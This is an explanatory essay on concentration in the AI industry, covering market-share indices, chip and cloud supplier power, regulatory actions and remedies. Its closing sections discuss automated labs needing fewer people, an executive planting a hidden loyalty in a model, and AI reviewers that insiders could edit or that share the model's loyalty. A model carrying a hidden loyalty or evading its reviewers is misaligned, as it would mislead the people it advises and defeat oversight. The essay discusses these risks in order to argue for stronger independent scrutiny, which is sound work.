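One company also supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, so the index for that step is at least 86² = 7,396.

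The model market looks much more concentrated by country. Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 frontier models that Akimitsu counted for 2025, and American ones released 68, which gives a concentration index of about 4,000. The index for 2026 is above 5,500, but it covers only 23 models.

### Why counting models is misleading

Measuring concentration by number of models gives a failed release the same weight as one that earns billions. Suppose five labs release two models each, and one lab earns 80% of the revenue while the others earn 5% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 2,000 when calculated from the number of models and 6,500 when calculated from revenue.

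The real gap also seems large. Anthropic earned $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion. If all other suppliers of frontier models together earned another $10 billion, these two labs would contribute about 2,840 points to the index. The others would have to earn around $19.5 billion for that contribution to fall below 1,800. Nobody can calculate the index precisely, because Google and Microsoft sell AI as part of their office software.

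OpenRouter's usage shares are an unreliable guide to revenue shares in the wider market. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July, but only 3.6% of businesses in Ramp's sample paid for open or Chinese models. OpenRouter's customers are evidently unusual, and cheap models can generate a lot of text without earning much.

Buyers who need more capable models have still fewer suppliers to choose from. A company that wants an agent to work on difficult research for days may find only three labs' models good enough. If those labs had equal shares of that market, its Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be 3,333, even if a hundred other models could answer simple questions.

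The index also depends on who counts as a separate company. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites figures showing that at the end of 2023, ChatGPT had 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft's products 30% and Google's 7%. Those shares contribute 2,470 to the index. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two partners as one company raises the figure to 4,810.

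A high concentration index does not prove that companies are overcharging. Akimitsu cites economists who warn that a company may gain market share simply because it is better than its rivals. A lab with the best model could have half the market and still face strong pressure to cut prices if a rival were only two months behind.

### What pushes the market together

Korinek and Vipra explain that AI might end up with few suppliers because building a model costs a lot, but serving one more customer costs little. A lab that spends $10 billion on a model has to recover $1,000 from each of 10 million customers, but only $100 from each of 100 million. The same model can also write code, edit text and plan holidays, so a lab can spread its costs over several industries.

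Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, each hoping to be the survivor, and then most of them left. AI lacks the network effects that contributed to that outcome, because a ChatGPT user gains little when another person joins. But users' habits and data favor existing suppliers in both industries. AI also has what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop, in which the lab with the best internal model improves it fastest.

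Growth in demand pushes toward less concentration, since a larger market can support more labs. Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether the cost of a frontier model or the expected profit would rise faster. If labs respond to a larger market by spending more on quality, as in Sutton's theory of sunk costs, growth alone will not bring in more labs.

The market has already changed faster than economists expected. Korinek and Vipra's first draft, from September 2023, described an industry that OpenAI dominated with GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of permanent dominance, although a lab with automated researchers might be harder to catch than OpenAI was.

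### One dominant lab

One lab could win most of the market if its AI made its own research much faster and rivals could not copy the results. Korinek and Vipra add that further progress must not become difficult too quickly, which also determines whether a head start compounds. The lab would also need enough chips to serve the customers it attracted, because those it couldn't serve would keep paying its rivals. If it reached 70% of the market and three others had 10% each, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would be 5,200.

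Concentration might not show up in revenue until quite late, because a lab that expected its AI to become far more valuable could use most of its chips for research and sell little. Its lead over rivals, measured in months, would probably start growing earlier. Rivals might also lose investors, and the price of the best available model might stop falling even as older models got cheaper.

The market shows little sign of becoming concentrated so far. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models were nearly level in September 2026, and open-weight models are only months behind. The main uncertainty is what labs have not released.

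### A few labs with most of the compute

If the leading labs can copy one another but nobody else can afford enough chips, several of them could stay at the top for years. Their ranking might change with each release without any newcomer joining them. A market split equally among four labs would have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,500.

Prices could stay well above costs in such a market, even if the models were almost identical. A lab has no reason to cut its price if its chips are already fully used, because it couldn't serve the extra customers. That protection from price competition would weaken once chips became plentiful.

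Korinek and Vipra saw xAI as evidence that anyone with enough money could enter the market, since its model ranked third 17 months after the company was founded. By 2026, xAI was renting much of its compute to Anthropic, so reaching the frontier may be easier than paying to stay there. However, xAI was still gaining business customers in October.

One sign of this outcome would be OpenAI and Anthropic raising their combined share of the world's AI compute far above the 15% to 20% they had at the end of 2025. Other signs would be medium-sized labs merging or giving up frontier training, and open-weight models falling more than a year behind.

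### Similar models, profitable products

Labs may instead fail to keep any important method private for long. If chips are also plentiful, profits will go to companies whose products are hard for customers to leave, as Narayanan and Kapur expect. The winner could be a lab with a popular assistant, but it could equally be Microsoft or a company that sells hospital software.

A thousand companies might offer AI models while the makers of two office suites decided which ones most employees used. A concentration index for model suppliers would then be misleadingly low, so the authorities would need to measure concentration in each kind of product.

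The price of using a model should fall close to the cost of running it. Companies would change models without telling their customers, and open models would earn a share of revenue closer to their share of use. None of this was true in 2026, when Anthropic charged far more than its models cost to run and open models earned very little.

### Profits for chip and cloud suppliers

AI can stay expensive even when labs compete, because a supplier they all depend on can raise its prices. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units of an AI service at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $20 to produce, all of it for chips. The table shows what happens if one company has no competitors in chips, in models, or in both.

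| Who has a monopoly | Price | Units sold | Chip supplier's profit | Labs' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $20 | 80 | $0 | $0 |
| The chip supplier | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | $0 |
| The lab | $60 | 40 | $0 | $1,600 |
| The supplier and the lab | $80 | 20 | $800 | $400 |

In the last case, the chip supplier charges the lab $60 and the lab adds $20, so customers pay $80. Splitting the lab into several competitors would lower the customers' price to $60, but the chip supplier would take all the profit. Customers would pay $20 only if both markets were competitive.

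A merger between the two monopolists would also lower the price to $60, because the combined company would add only one markup. Akimitsu attributes this result to the economist Joseph Spengler, who published it in 1950. But the merged company might refuse to sell chips to other labs, so customers could lose more in the long run than they gained from the lower price.

Compute suppliers already receive much of the money that AI labs take in. Anthropic spent more than half of its third-quarter revenue on compute, and in 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it earned from its own customers. The suppliers' profits are smaller than these payments, because a cloud company has to pay for chips, buildings and power.

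In 2026, compute became more expensive while AI became cheaper, which would increase suppliers' share of the profit. The price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the months to May, while the average price businesses paid for a million tokens fell by 41% between March and September. Customers also moved to cheaper models, so not all of that fall came out of the labs' margins.

A supplier's power over prices depends partly on its product's share of the buyer's costs. Compute made up about 57% of Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter, so a 10% rise in its price would raise total costs by nearly 6%. Gallium, a metal used in chips, accounts for so little of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would hardly matter. The danger is losing the supply altogether, because China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

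Labs can reduce their dependence on any one chip designer, as Anthropic has done by using chips from four companies. Avoiding TSMC or ASML is much harder, because the chip designers depend on the same few companies for packaging and machinery.

### What competition authorities have done

American authorities have studied AI partnerships but haven't broken one up. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The investments totaled more than $20 billion, according to the FTC's summary. In return, the cloud companies obtained shares in the labs or their revenue, and some rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to exclude others. FTC staff warned that the partnerships could affect other companies' access to compute and engineers, and noted that all three cloud companies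 also develop their own models.

The legal effect of the report is unclear. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FTC did the work under the previous administration. Some partnerships have also become less exclusive. In October 2024 OpenAI got its new investors, including Nvidia, to agree not to fund its rivals, but in 2026 Nvidia bought shares in Anthropic.

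The FTC is also investigating Microsoft. Fortune reported in November 2024 that the inquiry focused on how Microsoft combines its office and security software with its cloud services. The agency has since asked competitors about Microsoft bundling AI into Windows and Office, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI*. The FTC had made no final decision when that report was published.

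The European Union has gone further on cloud computing. On 8 December 2026 it designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The Act places special duties on large digital companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Neither service met the usual numerical thresholds, which include 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cloud companies mostly sell to businesses, so their users are hard to count.

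According to Kirkwood, the Commission found that proprietary technical features make the two clouds difficult to leave, and that heavy investment in AI is strengthening their position. The providers have six months to comply with rules on moving data and switching software, and could face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide annual revenue. The Commission is still investigating whether the Act suits cloud services, since few of its rules were written with them in mind.

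Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed on 16 October 2026 to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would allow the regulator to impose special rules. These could cover bundles, compatibility with competitors' software and customers' freedom to choose. More than a million British organizations use the products, according to *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026). *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the regulator is also looking at rivals to Copilot. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

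The European and British measures target companies around the frontier labs. They could help OpenAI or Anthropic reach customers who now get AI from Microsoft, but they would do little to stop one lab from pulling ahead through automated research.

Another problem is that the rules take a long time to apply. *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission opened its cloud investigations on 18 November 2025 and told Amazon and Microsoft in June 2026 that it expected to designate them. Including six months for compliance, the process will take almost 19 months. That may be fast enough for cloud companies that have led the market for nearly two decades. But a frontier model may lose most of its value in six months, so a lab could gain and lose a large lead before the rules applied.

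### Which remedy suits which outcome?

A remedy works best when it makes the scarce asset easier to obtain. It can also reduce the incentive to create that asset, or make it available to people who might misuse it.

| Outcome | Remedies that might help | Possible costs |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant lab | Equal access to its best models, disclosure of some research | Less reward for research, wider access to dangerous capabilities |
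| A few labs with most of the compute | Merger control, public compute | Higher public spending, more sites to secure |
| Similar models, profitable products | Interoperability, data portability, limits on bundling | Slower product changes, more routes for data theft |
| Profits for suppliers | Equal access to cloud capacity, support for new chip makers | Weaker incentives to build, expensive subsidies |

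Merger control can keep existing labs separate, but it can't create new ones. If a lab with 40% of the market bought one with 10%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would rise by 2 × 40 × 10 = 800. Blocking the purchase would keep the smaller lab independent, though that lab might still fail if it couldn't pay for chips.

Companies can also avoid a formal merger, as Microsoft did in 2024 when it hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI startup, and paid $650 million for a licence. Automated research would make such deals easier, because a buyer could license a lab's AI researchers and experimental records without hiring anyone. Competition authorities would have to examine large licences as well as share purchases. Korinek and Vipra argue that authorities should act before such deals close, because nobody can take back secrets that a buyer has already learned.

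Public compute would help universities and small labs, but it would be expensive at frontier scale. Providing a tenth of the compute Anthropic paid for in the third quarter would cost almost $1 billion a quarter. It would be cheaper to require cloud companies to offer rival labs the same terms as their own labs. This would make it harder to exclude rivals, but it wouldn't produce more chips, and a cloud company might build less if it had to share scarce capacity with competitors.

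Mandatory disclosure is the most direct way to limit a private research lead. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring leading labs to share some research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. Disclosure could also discourage research. Suppose a lab spends $2 billion to discover a method that earns it an extra $500 million a month until rivals have it. With a six-month lead, the lab earns an extra $3 billion, for a profit of $1 billion. If it had to publish after two months, it would earn only $1 billion, less than it spent, and would have no financial reason to do the research.

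Disclosure could also help criminals and hostile governments, and wider access to the best models would make distillation easier. Korinek and Vipra accept that society may eventually have to give up some competition to keep dangerous systems safe. They also warn that competition can lead labs to neglect safety research. The right number of labs may therefore depend on whether careless racing or unchecked control is the greater danger.

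Interoperability means that products from different companies can work together. It suits a market where models are similar but customers tend to stay with one product, because it would let them connect a new assistant to their old files and business systems. Korinek and Vipra recommend common standards for model interfaces, as well as services that sell access to several models for one fee. But standards make it harder to introduce features that don't fit them, and every new connection needs protection against attackers.

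Data portability lets customers take their records to another company. It is probably less risky than making companies share everyone's data, because each customer chooses what to move. Korinek and Vipra point out that sharing data between companies can conflict with privacy law. They suggest regulators could instead stop a company from using data collected in one business to train models for another. This would reduce the advantage of owning both a cloud service and a lab, but might make some products worse.

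None of these remedies is easy to apply to the most concentrated suppliers. Akimitsu argues that American antitrust law can't deal with markets that foreign companies or governments control, and that governments have to rely on export controls and industrial policy. A new supplier could make the supply chain more resilient even if it cost more to run, but it would take years to build.

Competition can also reduce the money available for public programs. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) estimates how productive AI must become before governments could use its profits to fund a transfer worth 11% of US output, enough for a basic income. If governments collect about 15% of AI profits, AI must be 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation on the tasks it can automate. The requirement falls to 3.2 times if they collect a third. Monopoly lowers these requirements by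 raising profits, but Nayebi doesn't recommend it for that reason.

In the earlier chip example, moving from a monopoly to full competition removes $1,600 of profit that a government could have taxed. Customers gain $2,400 because they can buy 80 units at $20 each instead of 40 at $60 each. Society is $800 better off, but a government that had counted on taxing the profits would have to tax something else.

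### Fewer people in control

A market with five equal labs has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,000, whether each lab answers to thousands of people or to one. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that a company's decisions can act like private government when people depend on its service, can't easily replace it, can't see how the company makes decisions and can't effectively appeal them. A lab could have this power without charging high prices, for example by deciding which research its AI will help with.

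Automated research could also concentrate this power inside the lab. Today a lab needs researchers, engineers and security staff to build a model, and any of them can object, refuse to help or tell an outsider. If AI systems did nearly all the work, a few executives could change a model without persuading many people. This could happen without bad intentions, because executives might replace expensive staff with cheaper and faster AI, or keep the staff but stop involving them in important decisions.

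If each person who knows about serious misconduct has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99% when 100 people know, 40% when ten know, and 14% when three know. Real employees influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative. But a small group is easier to keep silent, and easier for a criminal or a government to threaten.

An executive could, for example, give a widely used model a hidden loyalty, so that it favored the executive's interests when advising companies or officials. Dozens of people might have a chance to notice this in an ordinary lab, but in a highly automated one the executive might control both the system that trained the model and the one that checked it. An honest leader could also do great harm by continuing with a bad safety plan that nobody was in a position to challenge.

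Public ownership or a government supervisor inside the lab would not automatically solve this. If AI did almost all of the lab's work, an official who took control would need far less cooperation from staff than at a company that depended on them. Competition between labs helps only partly, because customers can't leave over misconduct they don't know about.

Frontier labs still employ many researchers, and automation could increase hiring for a while if it made each person more productive. The risk of a few people controlling a lab's research would be growing if fewer people had to approve a training run, or if staff lost access to records they used to see. Total headcount might not reflect this, since a lab could hire thousands of salespeople while three people directed its research.

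### Could AI strengthen scrutiny instead?

AI could also help people check much more of what a lab does. Suppose automated researchers make 10,000 changes to a lab's code each day. If one person can carefully review 50 a day, checking them all would take 200 people. If an AI reviewer flagged the most suspicious 1%, two people could check those. A board or regulator with few technical staff could use a similar system to search experiment records and compare them with what executives had reported.

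There is a strong case that automation need not weaken oversight. Labs could spend some of the money they save on research staff on better audits. AI could also help employees understand parts of the project outside their specialty, and fear of losing a job wouldn't influence an AI reviewer.

The reviewer is useful only if the people it checks can't control it. An executive who can edit its instructions or delete its records can hide misconduct from it. A reviewer built from the same model as the researchers may share their blind spots or any hidden loyalty. It would be safer to give outside evaluators their own models, records that the lab can't alter and the right to question staff directly. The lab would lose some secrecy, and the evaluators would become another target for thieves.

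Marciniak recommends combining competition policy with public research capacity, interoperability and enforceable rights to review decisions. Public research capacity matters especially for AI-assisted scrutiny, because a regulator can lose access to its only capable AI model if it rents that model from the company it is investigating. Oversight could also be easier in a market with several strong labs, since a regulator could use one lab's model to check another's.
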